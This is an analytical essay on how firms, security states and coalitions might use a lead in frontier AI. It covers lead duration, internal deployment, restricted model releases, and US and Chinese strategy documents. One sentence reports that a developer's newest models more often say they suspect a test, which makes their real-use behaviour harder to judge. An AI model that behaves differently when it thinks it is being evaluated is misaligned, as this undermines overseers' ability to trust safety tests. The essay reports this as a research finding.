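# How a company, a security state or an international coalition would use a lead in AI

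## What an AI lead is, who could own it and what choices the owner faces

A small number of organisations build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and at any given moment one of them is ahead. In late 2026 these organisations are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write software, draft documents or do mathematics on request. Some scholars have proposed that a state, or several states together, should run the leading project instead. Whoever is ahead has to decide whether to sell the system, use it alone, pass on some of the gains, hide it or slow down. A company, a security state and an international coalition have different reasons for each choice, so they might use the same system quite differently.

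### What counts as a lead

An AI lead is the number of months a rival would need to match the leader's best system, whether or not that system is for sale.

A firm could have the largest share of the AI market and still be months behind the leader, because customers often buy a cheaper system than the best one, and developers encourage them to. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it kept recommending an older model, Opus 5.5, for everyday tasks, although the new model did better on nearly every test the company ran, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

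A lead in chips is not the same as an AI lead, since chips are only an input. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) assumes that computing power will keep driving AI progress. If so, the United States and its allies have a large advantage, because they are the main or sole makers of the most advanced chips. He also lists developments that would weaken the link between computing power and progress, such as better algorithms or training spread over many sites. He describes American export controls as cutting China off from advanced chips altogether. Yet Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

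A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its owner to dominate all rivals if it chose to. Whether a lead is that large depends on what the system can do and how rivals can respond, as well as how many months the lead lasts. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed ahead for nearly a year but did not give the company a decisive strategic advantage.

### Internal and external deployment

External deployment means giving customers, agencies or the public access to an AI system. Internal deployment means using it inside the organisation that built it, for example to speed up that organisation's research. OpenAI deploys GPT-6.2 Sol, a November 2026 model, both ways. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company offers it to customers, and many of its employees use it as their default.

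With Sol, the two kinds of deployment go together, but they don't have to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, predicts that developers will first use the world's most advanced systems inside their own companies, for valuable work such as automating AI research. An owner that does this can profit from a lead before it sells anything.

### How long leads last

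Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Epoch AI counts 17 further leaders up to June 2026. Their median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

The seven-week figure is for how long a single model leads, though, and companies often replace their own leading model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led for 194 days without a break. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were effectively tied at 161.3 and 161.0 points, each with an error range more than ten points wide. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points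 a year since September 2024, so a difference of 0.3 points equals about a week of progress.

A longer gap separates the best closed models from the best open-weight ones, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download and run. Epoch AI put this gap at four months on average between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. If the open model must have the higher central score, the gap grows to six months. Open models trailed by eight points on average, which at 14 points a year is nearly seven months. The estimate therefore ranges from four to seven months, depending on how sure one wants to be that the open model has caught up.

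The size of the lead also depends on the field. In hacking and cyber defence, open models trail by six to seven months, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Public benchmarks may understate the gap, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong that compares them with private benchmarks. A plausible reason, which Epoch gives, is that developers of open models tune them harder to public tests.

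Which model leads can depend on the test. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable, after excluding nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable.

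### Why the public lead may not be the true one

All these figures compare systems that outsiders can test. Suppose one firm releases a model in January, and its rival already has an equally good one in-house but releases it in March. The first firm appears to have a two-month lead when it has none. The figures can also understate a lead. If the first firm has a better model by March but uses it only internally, it is still ahead even though the rival's release seems to close the gap.

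Epoch concedes that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data table lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without an index score. Denar's news report *Anthropic шокираше* says that selected partners had Fable 5.2 for some time before the public did. It also relays a finding by the independent evaluation group METR that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the company's pace of progress, with many uncertainties. According to StartupCafe's *Anthropic lansează modelul AI Fable 5.2*, Anthropic says that AI writes over 90% of its code under engineers' supervision. If METR is even roughly right, a developer's unreleased models could help it extend a lead that outsiders cannot see.

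Governments are not much better placed than rivals to find out. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that most legal duties begin when a developer releases a system externally, and that regulators and the public get no comparable signal when a system is used internally. The owner may be unsure too. Anthropic admits that its newest models say they suspect a test more often than earlier models did, and that this makes it harder to judge how they behave in real use.

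### Three kinds of owner

The owner of an AI lead is whoever decides what the leading system is for and who may use it, even if someone else pays for it.

A *profit-seeking firm* is a company whose investors expect a return. The term includes public benefit corporations, whose charters include a social purpose alongside profit.

A *security state* is a government acting through its military, intelligence and national-security bodies. It cares about relative gain, which is how far an improvement puts it ahead of a rival rather than how much better off it becomes. For example, if AI helps to discover a drug that cures as many people in a rival country as at home, the state has made no relative gain, even though both populations benefit greatly.

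A *coalition* consists of several states, with or without companies, that own one project under an agreement on costs, control and returns.

Real organisations mix the three types. Belfield's example is the programme that built the F-35 fighter aircraft. The American government leads it, Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors build the aircraft, and allied countries pay in at three tiers that determine how much technology they receive and how early they get access. A government can also be both an AI company's customer and its overseer. It is still useful to consider the pure types separately because each isolates one motive, and understanding the effect of each motive makes it easier to predict what a mixed organisation will do.

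### Four choices

The owner of an AI lead chooses whether to reveal what it has or keep it secret, whether to deploy it carefully or recklessly, and whether to press on with the next system or hold back. It also chooses whether to share the benefits, which means deliberately transferring money, access or means of development to people who would not get them through ordinary trade. Selling subscriptions is therefore not benefit sharing, even if the product is useful.

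Reckless deployment is using or releasing a system when its total expected harm, counting everyone affected, exceeds its total expected benefit, given what the owner knew or could easily have learned. A reckless release can still be profitable for the owner. Suppose a release has an expected benefit of 100, of which the owner captures 30, and an expected harm of 150, of which the owner bears 10. The owner can expect to gain 20, while the world as a whole can expect to lose 50. Race models, which are formal accounts of rivals who trade safety for speed, start from gaps like this.

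The release of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is a borderline case of recklessness. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. The test was cheap enough that Z.ai could have run something like it before the release, and nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. But an attack built in a test harms no one, defenders can use the same skill, and the best closed models had reached that general level in cyber tasks half a year earlier. Whether the release was reckless under the definition depends on how its total expected harm compares with its total expected benefit, and the test measured neither.

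Holding back means delaying or forgoing, because of the danger, a training run, use or release that the owner could carry out. A firm that waits for more chips is not holding back, and neither is one that keeps a model in-house to stay ahead of competitors. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is a borderline case. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, it runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but without the blocks on high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests, and Anthropic limits it to verified organisations in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic is holding back in that it forgoes a general release of the unrestricted version, evidently because of the danger. But it has not delayed training or selling the underlying model, and it still supplies the unrestricted version to chosen organisations.

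Outsiders can't tell whether an owner is hiding a system for advantage or holding it back out of caution unless they have some evidence of the owner's motive.

### Belfield's ranking

Belfield is unusually explicit about which owner would do best. He ranks a private project, a national project and a "US-led Allied" partnership of governments and companies from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on each of seven properties.

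| Property | What Belfield means by it | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept it as fair, and it spreads the benefits broadly | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | It can prevent theft of the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | It deploys nothing until rigorous tests show that the system is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | It avoids harmful races that lead to shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
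| Peaceful | It does not risk instability or violent conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | The deployer is unlikely to turn AI against others' rights, for instance to concentrate power | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It has a realistic chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven. Belfield argues that competitors, shareholders and dwindling cash push companies to deploy quickly, and that companies do not pay for the harm they cause others. States can impose the strictest security, but a national project concentrates power and frightens other states into racing or making threats. An allied project would have several decision-makers for one computing cluster and could signal peaceful intent more credibly. However, it would be hard to start, whereas private projects already exist.

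He gives each project about a paragraph, measures nothing, and acknowledges that the field has no consensus on the matter. The numbers are only ranks. They don't show how far apart the projects are or how much each column matters, so adding up the columns would be meaningless.

One of Belfield's arguments also looks shaky given his own description of the project. The allied project ranks first on safety partly because it would have several decision-makers, yet he expects the American government to make the final decisions and only consult allies and companies. Their real power would be the threat to withdraw. But he also notes that East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence, so it is hard to see them using that threat freely. His coalition is also narrow, since he considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

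Still, the ranking is specific enough to be proved wrong, so it is worth testing. Of his seven properties, "safe" bears on recklessness and holding back, and "legitimate" bears partly on sharing. None covers secrecy as such ("secure" concerns theft), although he argues elsewhere in the paper that a joint project would find it harder to hide the start of a training run.

### What evidence there is

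Nobody has yet held an AI lead that was both large and lasting, so we can only infer what an owner would do with one. Four kinds of evidence can inform that inference.

An analyst can work out the *incentives* even of an owner that does not exist yet. But the answer follows from the payoffs the analyst assumes, and real organisations contain people with other goals.

*Stated plans*, such as company charters and national strategies, show what an owner wants others to believe it will do. The owner wrote them before it had the lead, when it could make promises without giving up much.

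*Older technologies* show how firms, states and coalitions actually behaved over decades, including when things went badly, but it is unclear how closely these technologies resemble AI. Belfield points out that CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory often used as a model for joint AI projects, has no significant military use, whereas advanced AI does. A thief could also copy an AI model, which is impossible with a particle accelerator.

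*Present conduct* is the most direct evidence, but also the most uneven. Companies built the models that have led Epoch's index, so there is very little evidence of how states or coalitions behave as owners. The companies' leads have also been only weeks or months, with a rival close behind, so their behavior is weak evidence of how they would act with a three-year lead.

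## What a profit-seeking firm would do with a lead

A firm with the best AI system can sell it or keep it for its own use. The simplest argument that it will sell has four premises:

1. The lead will soon fade, so the firm must earn money from it quickly.
2. The firm owes huge sums for computing power and needs revenue to pay them.
3. Customers will pay extra for the best system.
4. If the firm does not sell, a rival will sell something similar and take the customers.

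### How well the argument holds up

Leads fade fast, and the models that have topped Epoch AI's index stayed there for a median of about seven weeks. But selling a model may shorten the lead, because rivals can question the model and train their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the company added classifiers, programs that screen requests, partly to catch such attempts. A firm that expects its lead to fade in five months if it sells might therefore keep it longer by not selling.

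Anthropic also has large computing bills. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. It has since committed to spending much more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company will pay SpaceXAI, itself an AI developer, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, and Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years. Together, these payments average about $4 billion a month.

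Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to pay those two suppliers for nearly three years without selling anything. But it has other commitments, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at roughly $800 billion, so the company can't go without revenue for long. It could instead sell its second-best model and keep the best one.

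A firm that waited to sell its best model would lose the premium that customers pay for the best one available. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it was the smartest model the public could buy, and it cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The premium doesn't last. In April 2026 Anthropic priced Claude Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a customer sends) and $125 per million output tokens. By November a better model, Mythos 5.2, cost $8 and $40. Cheaper computing may explain part of the drop, but a firm that waits to sell should still expect a lower price.

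Rivals also move quickly. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April, and by the end of the month OpenAI had announced its own cybersecurity model for approved users, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026). In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) says more generally that if one company forgoes a profitable product because it would harm society, another may fill the gap.

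But a rival can fill the gap only if it has a comparable system. A firm with a two-year lead would have no such rival and no reason to hurry, and it could cover its bills by selling older models. The argument therefore explains why today's companies sell, but it applies much less to a company that is far ahead.

### Four ways to make money from a lead

Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a firm can sell it and use it internally at the same time. But computing power is scarce, and a chip serving customers can't also run the firm's experiments.

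*Open sale* pays when many customers want the system, the firm has enough chips to serve them, and rivals will soon catch up anyway.

*Sale to selected customers* is profitable when chips are scarce, because the firm can serve whoever pays most. Some buyers will also pay for exclusivity. Richard Waters points out in *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity* that a software company with access to Mythos could tell its customers that its products were "Mythos-vetted", while a competitor without access could not. If the system is one that criminals would misuse, restricting sales also protects the firm from blame.

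A firm benefits from using its AI system in its own research when the system helps to build the next one much faster. The firm could do this quietly, although investors and staff would press it to reveal its progress.

*Entry into customers' markets* pays when the firm would earn more by doing its customers' work than by supplying them with a model. Anthropic's prospectus effectively put its market at $40 trillion, the estimated value of the work that "knowledge workers" did worldwide in 2025. To compete for that work, a firm would need expertise, licences and a sales force in each industry. It would also alarm customers, who might switch to another supplier. But they can't switch if nobody else has an equally good system, so this option becomes more attractive as the lead grows. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks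 were early users of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic now runs its own product, Claude Security, on Mythos 5.2.

### An illustrative example

As an invented example, suppose a firm would earn $4 billion a month by selling its system, but rivals would then catch up in five months. If the firm kept the system to itself, its lead would last eight months. Once rivals catch up, the system earns nothing extra either way.

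Selling brings in 4 × 5 = $20 billion. Exclusive use beats that only if it is worth more than 20 ÷ 8 = $2.5 billion a month. More generally, the firm keeps the system to itself if:

*monthly value of exclusive use > monthly sales × (months of lead if sold ÷ months of lead if kept)*

If selling did not shorten the lead at all, exclusive use would have to be worth the full $4 billion.

The $2.5 billion figure assumes that a firm that sells access to its system gets no value from using the system itself. Suppose the firm can serve customers and still do the same internal work, worth *v* a month. Selling access then yields $20 billion + 5*v* and keeping the system private yields 8*v*, so keeping it private pays more only if *v* is above about $6.7 billion. Real firms fall between these two cases, depending on how much computing power their customers take away from research.

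A firm has more reason to keep an AI system for itself if the system speeds up AI research. Suppose a successor normally takes 12 months to build, but the system cuts this to six if the firm devotes all its chips to research. A firm that keeps the system finishes the successor two months before rivals match the original. A firm that sells it has too few chips left for the speed-up, so its successor still takes 12 months. Rivals match the original after five months and have another seven in which to overtake the firm. If the successor's lead is worth a further $20 billion that the seller would have missed, that alone earns the firm $2.5 billion for each of the eight months of exclusive use. This is exactly the break-even point, so any other benefit would make keeping the system more profitable than selling it.

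Once the firm has the successor, it will face the same choice and could decide to wait again based on the same calculation. It could keep waiting until it runs short of money or its research stops speeding up.

### How close companies are to that point

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI, and that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. METR later estimated, with some uncertainty, that AI had roughly doubled the pace. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is now to "close the loop" by having its AI systems improve their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. All this suggests that a company's internal use of AI is becoming more valuable.

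Anthropic has nevertheless kept selling, but it restricts the use of its models in AI development. Its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. With Fable 5, it added classifiers that block work on frontier language models, such as building training systems or designing AI chips. In its apps, a weaker model handles the blocked requests. Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up developers who may have weaker safeguards. Its own staff used the underlying model extensively before the release.

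The software developer Simon Willison objected to the first version of the block, which degraded answers without telling the user. He suggested instead that the company with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier research, and that everyone else should be able to. After protests, Anthropic stopped secretly degrading answers and openly switched users to a weaker model, but it kept the restriction. Whatever the motive, a block like this is a way to hold on to a lead while giving up few sales. It denies rivals the use that would help them most, but by Anthropic's account it leaves the vast majority of AI development unaffected.

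### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Two releases in 2026 show companies choosing who could use their best models.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company claimed in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access for defensive use to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay the $25 and $125 rates. It said it did not plan a general release.

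Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale. Fable 5 blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had only recently considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. The company kept the unblocked version, Mythos 5, for vetted partners. It has since widened access to the Mythos line, and in October opened a three-tier scheme that security teams can apply to join.

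OpenAI sold access to GPT-6 Astra but restricted its cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Prices started at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Only a small group of testers, including the American government, got the full cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's employees had been using Astra for weeks by then, according to the company's *GPT‑6 Astra*.

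### Caution or commerce?

Some of this is hard to explain by profit alone. OpenAI released Astra several weeks late, partly because of a training pause and partly because it took extra time over safety. The delay held up sales to every customer, including those with no interest in hacking. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, which customers dislike.

Other facts suggest commercial motives. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream. A special tier for defenders is therefore also a product. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Waters cites, said that Anthropic was already straining to meet demand for its coding agent and could not have served Mythos to everyone. The alarm was also useful publicity when investors worried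 that AI models were becoming interchangeable and both companies were moving towards stock market listings.

Much of the evidence fits both a safety motive and a profit motive. Anthropic's launch partners maintain some of the world's most important software and are also very rich potential customers. The $100 million in credits helped them fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The credits also served as a free trial, and cost at most 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for that half-year. Willison, who was not among the chosen users, found the security risks credible and thought the delay reasonable.

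Waters concluded that outsiders cannot tell how much of the restriction was caution and how much was self-interest. That was true in April, when a shortage of chips and a fear of misuse would have led to the same decision. But in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company still vetted everyone who used that model, although it sold the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2. A shortage of chips can't explain this, since removing Fable's blocks should not increase the computing power the model needs. Concern about misuse can explain it, but so can fear of lawsuits and regulation, which is a commercial motive.

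### Does legal form change the aim?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Bostrom argues that this form gives a company more freedom to sacrifice profit for ethical values or the public good, but that American law already gives the boards of ordinary companies considerable freedom. Since the form allows restraint but does little to require it, who controls the board matters more than the company's legal form.

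A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation since a restructuring in October 2025, which also ended an earlier cap on investors' profits. But the company's leaders, rather than the foundation, judge whether a model is safe enough to sell. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards, the leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

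Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes the share structure that the company disclosed in October 2026, before its planned stock-market listing. Public investors get one vote per share, while the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days, that share lapses after a 450-day transition. Until it lapses, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi.

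Outside shareholders can't force Anthropic to sell a model that it wants to hold back. But this protects the founders' judgement, whether good or bad. thezvi thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own. The founders also need money for computing power, however many votes they have.

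### What shareholders want besides profit

Bostrom gives a different reason to doubt that a leading AI firm would pursue profit alone. Its products may change the world so much that they affect shareholders not only through their dividends. He therefore expects shareholders' non-monetary interests to influence such a firm more than they would influence a typical company.

If a dangerous release raises the firm's share price by 20%, someone with $10,000 in shares gains $2,000. If the release also adds one in a thousand to her chance of dying in a catastrophe, she would probably rather the firm held back. A founder with $10 billion in shares runs the same risk but gains $2 billion, and might decide differently. Shareholders are therefore most likely to restrain the firm when many small shareholders have real votes, which Bostrom proposes and Anthropic's share structure prevents.

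Competition weakens this restraint further. If a rival would release something just as dangerous anyway, the small shareholder faces the same risk and loses her $2,000 by voting no. Her other interests would therefore restrain the firm most when it was far ahead. But they might not always restrain it, since a shareholder with an incurable disease might want the firm to go faster.

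## What national strategy documents say states would do with AI superiority

A security state judges an AI lead mainly by how it changes the balance of power with rivals, so it might withhold a system from a rival even when selling it would be profitable. Governments have published what they want from AI, so we can check whether they say they reason this way.

### Why denial can be worth as much as possession

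Suppose an AI system that finds flaws in computer networks is worth 10 units to any state that has it. A state that cares about relative gain subtracts something if its rival has the system too:

*value to the state = own gain − k × rival's gain*

The number *k* measures how much the state minds its rival's gain. The state ignores its rival if *k* is 0 and cares only about the gap between them if *k* is 1.

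| Who has the system | Value if k = 0 | Value if k = 0.5 | Value if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both states | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Only this state | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the rival | 0 | −5 | −10 |

Getting the system is always worth 10 to the state, and keeping it from the rival is worth 10 × *k*. When *k* = 1, keeping it from the rival is worth as much as having it, so a system that both states have is worth nothing to either of them, however useful it is.

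A high *k* makes sense for some military tools. A state can exploit a flaw in a rival's network only until the rival repairs it, and a rival with the same AI system can find and repair it first. But a system that diagnoses cancer works just as well if the rival has one too, so even a suspicious government has less reason to withhold it.

A state that thinks this way will also accept losses to keep technology from a rival. If a ban on chip exports means its own industry loses 4 units and the rival loses 6, the state gains overall whenever *k* is above two-thirds. The chip makers, who bear the loss, would oppose the ban at any *k*. With allies, *k* can change sign because an ally's strength adds to the state's own, so the same government may give an ally what it refuses a rival.

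The account holds only up to a point. At *k* = 1, an accident in which both countries lost 10 units would count as no loss, and no sane government believes that. A state with several rivals also can't safely weaken itself to hurt one of them, since the others would gain on it. Denial can also backfire if it drives the rival to build its own version.

If governments care about relative gain, we would expect their strategies to define the goal as a lead over rivals rather than a level of ability. We would also expect governments to accept losses in order to limit rivals' AI, and to share AI mainly with allies.

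### Six documents and five questions

Five of the documents compared here are American. President Joe Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress* on 19 November. The commission only advises Congress, but all 12 of its members voted for the report.

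Donald Trump's administration issued the other three. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July 2025, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces most of its text. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, sent senior Pentagon officials an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the defence department. Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June.

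The Chinese document is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Premier Li Qiang announced it a few days after the American plan came out, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a summary by the American standards body ANSI.

In the table, "central" means a main purpose backed by measures, and "present" means an aim given less weight. The commission's row covers only its proposals on advanced AI and export controls.

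| Document | Military and intelligence use | Denial to rivals | Export or sharing with partners | Economic growth | Safety limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden White House, October 2024 | Central: "harness powerful AI, with appropriate safeguards" | Present: protects models and methods from foreign spies | Present: studies joint development with "select allies and partners" | Present: competition, skilled immigration, computing power | Central: model tests, banned uses, rules for risky uses |
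| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, November 2024 | Not spelled out | Central: "limiting China's access to and development of advanced technologies" | Present: seeks foreign support for export controls | Minor: limits the harm that controls do to allied economies | None |
| Action Plan, July 2025, in AGORA's copy | Central: "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" | Central: "Denying our foreign adversaries access" to computing power | Central: exports to "America's AI alliance" | Central: less regulation, more energy and chip factories | Present: tests for security risks, research on reliability |
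| Department of War, January 2026 | Central: an "AI-first" force | None in the public text, which aims to outpace rivals | Minor: draws on allies' abilities and investment | Minor: one purpose of national AI dominance | Subordinate: "speed wins" |
| Trump White House, June 2026 | Central: "technological overmatch" | Present: protects models from theft and copying | Minor: shares findings about foreign threats | Minor: guards against foreign threats to economic security | Present: "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" |
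| Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, July 2025 | Not among the themes ANSI lists | Not among the themes ANSI lists | Central: AI as "an international public good" | Present: infrastructure and use across industries | Present: AI should be safe and controllable |

### Both presidents wanted a gap

Biden and Trump disagreed about much of AI policy, but both said the goal was to stay ahead. The Biden White House wanted to "preserve and expand United States advantages in AI" and warned of losing ground to competitors. In his foreword to the 2025 White House plan, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A year later the White House promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". As the relative-gains account predicts, these goals are relative to rivals, so a rival's progress can prevent the United States from meeting them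 even if American systems keep improving.

Both presidents may still have cared about more than the gap. Hegseth quotes an executive order in which dominance is a means to "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". In the Biden memorandum, success included effective global norms. Companies also say that they lead, mostly to persuade customers to buy from them.

A "decisive" strategic advantage would make it possible to subdue all rivals, but neither president's document describes using AI to do that. The public documents hardly discuss what the country would do once it had such a lead.

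The commission's most famous proposal has the same gap. The commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. Congress would let the government sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, so that the project had national priority. These two measures, the only ones the proposal named, are ways to get AGI first, and neither covers what the government should do with it.

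In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers this omission dangerous. She expects that a government-run American project would probably aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries, and she agrees that authoritarian states must not dominate the world with it. But she argues that a plan that ends when AGI is reached is not enough. The project would need to know in advance how to use a decisive advantage without violence, leave adversaries their sovereignty and avoid provoking an attack. She concedes that this may be impossible, in which case the government should turn to diplomacy instead.

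### What the armed forces would use it for

Hegseth's strategy is much more specific about how AI would be used. He ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. One project would build AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to help commanders with everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Another would turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The others include simulated combat, and contests in which elite units work with technologists on new ways of fighting. The GenAI.mil project would give three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models.

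If the Department of War carries this out, it will use AI in thousands of ordinary tasks as well as a few secret weapons. It would then be hard to hide that a model exists, but easier to hide what particular units do with it. The department's advantage would also depend on how well its staff use AI, as well as on having the best model. Hegseth evidently agrees, since he wants to measure how quickly units adopt and update their systems.

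### The state as a hurried customer

Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission, told Axios (2025) that the government would have to contract with AI companies for the work, although the commission's talk of a Manhattan Project suggests that the state would own the leading system. He thought it "critical for the United States to be the first mover" and left the details to the executive branch. Companies still build the leading systems two years after the report.

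Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants the military to be using new models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for buying them. In June 2026 the White House, believing that national-security staff had worse AI than the public could buy, ordered agencies to close the gap.

Even if they met the 30-day target, they would still be behind the developers. A company that uses a model in-house for weeks before releasing it is ahead of both its government and its competitors, unless it gives officials privileged access, as OpenAI did with Astra's full hacking abilities.

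A government that depends on a company for weapons and intelligence will worry that the company could refuse its requests. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to add wording to AI contracts that permits "any lawful use". NSPM-11 went further by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. This would rule out the kind of vendor limits at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

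The government may also be able to become an owner. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defence, might allow him to reserve the computing power needed to train frontier models for a single state project. Companies could then no longer train these models independently, even if the government never nationalised them. Whether the law gives the president this power is contested.

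### Withholding from rivals and supplying allies

The Action Plan comes closest to pure relative-gains reasoning in its passages on chips. The administration treats computing power as essential to both the economy and new military capabilities, and concludes that it must deny adversaries access to this resource. It proposes exploring location checks on advanced chips to detect smuggling. It also wants export controls on components of chip-making machines, because existing rules cover the major systems but miss many of their parts.

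These measures suggest that the administration wants more than export revenue, since they give up chip sales to buyers in rival countries. The administration is also willing to put economic pressure on allies. If allied countries sell rivals what the United States withholds, the AGORA text proposes secondary tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to certain foreign-made goods.

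The other documents propose less direct ways to deny AI to rivals. The Biden White House focused on preventing the theft of "critical technical artifacts", such as a model's weights, that would make it much cheaper for someone else to recreate the model's abilities. NSPM-11 offers willing companies help with vetting staff, securing data centres and resisting distillation by rivals. Preventing theft fits the relative-gains account but is weak evidence for it, because any owner would want to do the same. The commission's proposal is stronger evidence, because it wanted a task force to limit China's own *development* of certain technologies as well as its access to American ones.

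The Trump administration wants the reverse for allies, and proposes to export chips, models, software and standards to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". It says these countries would otherwise buy from rivals and come to depend on them. The exports would earn money and deny China customers and influence. Partners would have to pay and meet American security requirements, so this is not benefit sharing. The Biden memorandum came closer to benefit sharing by making "equitable access to AI's benefits" a goal of foreign policy.

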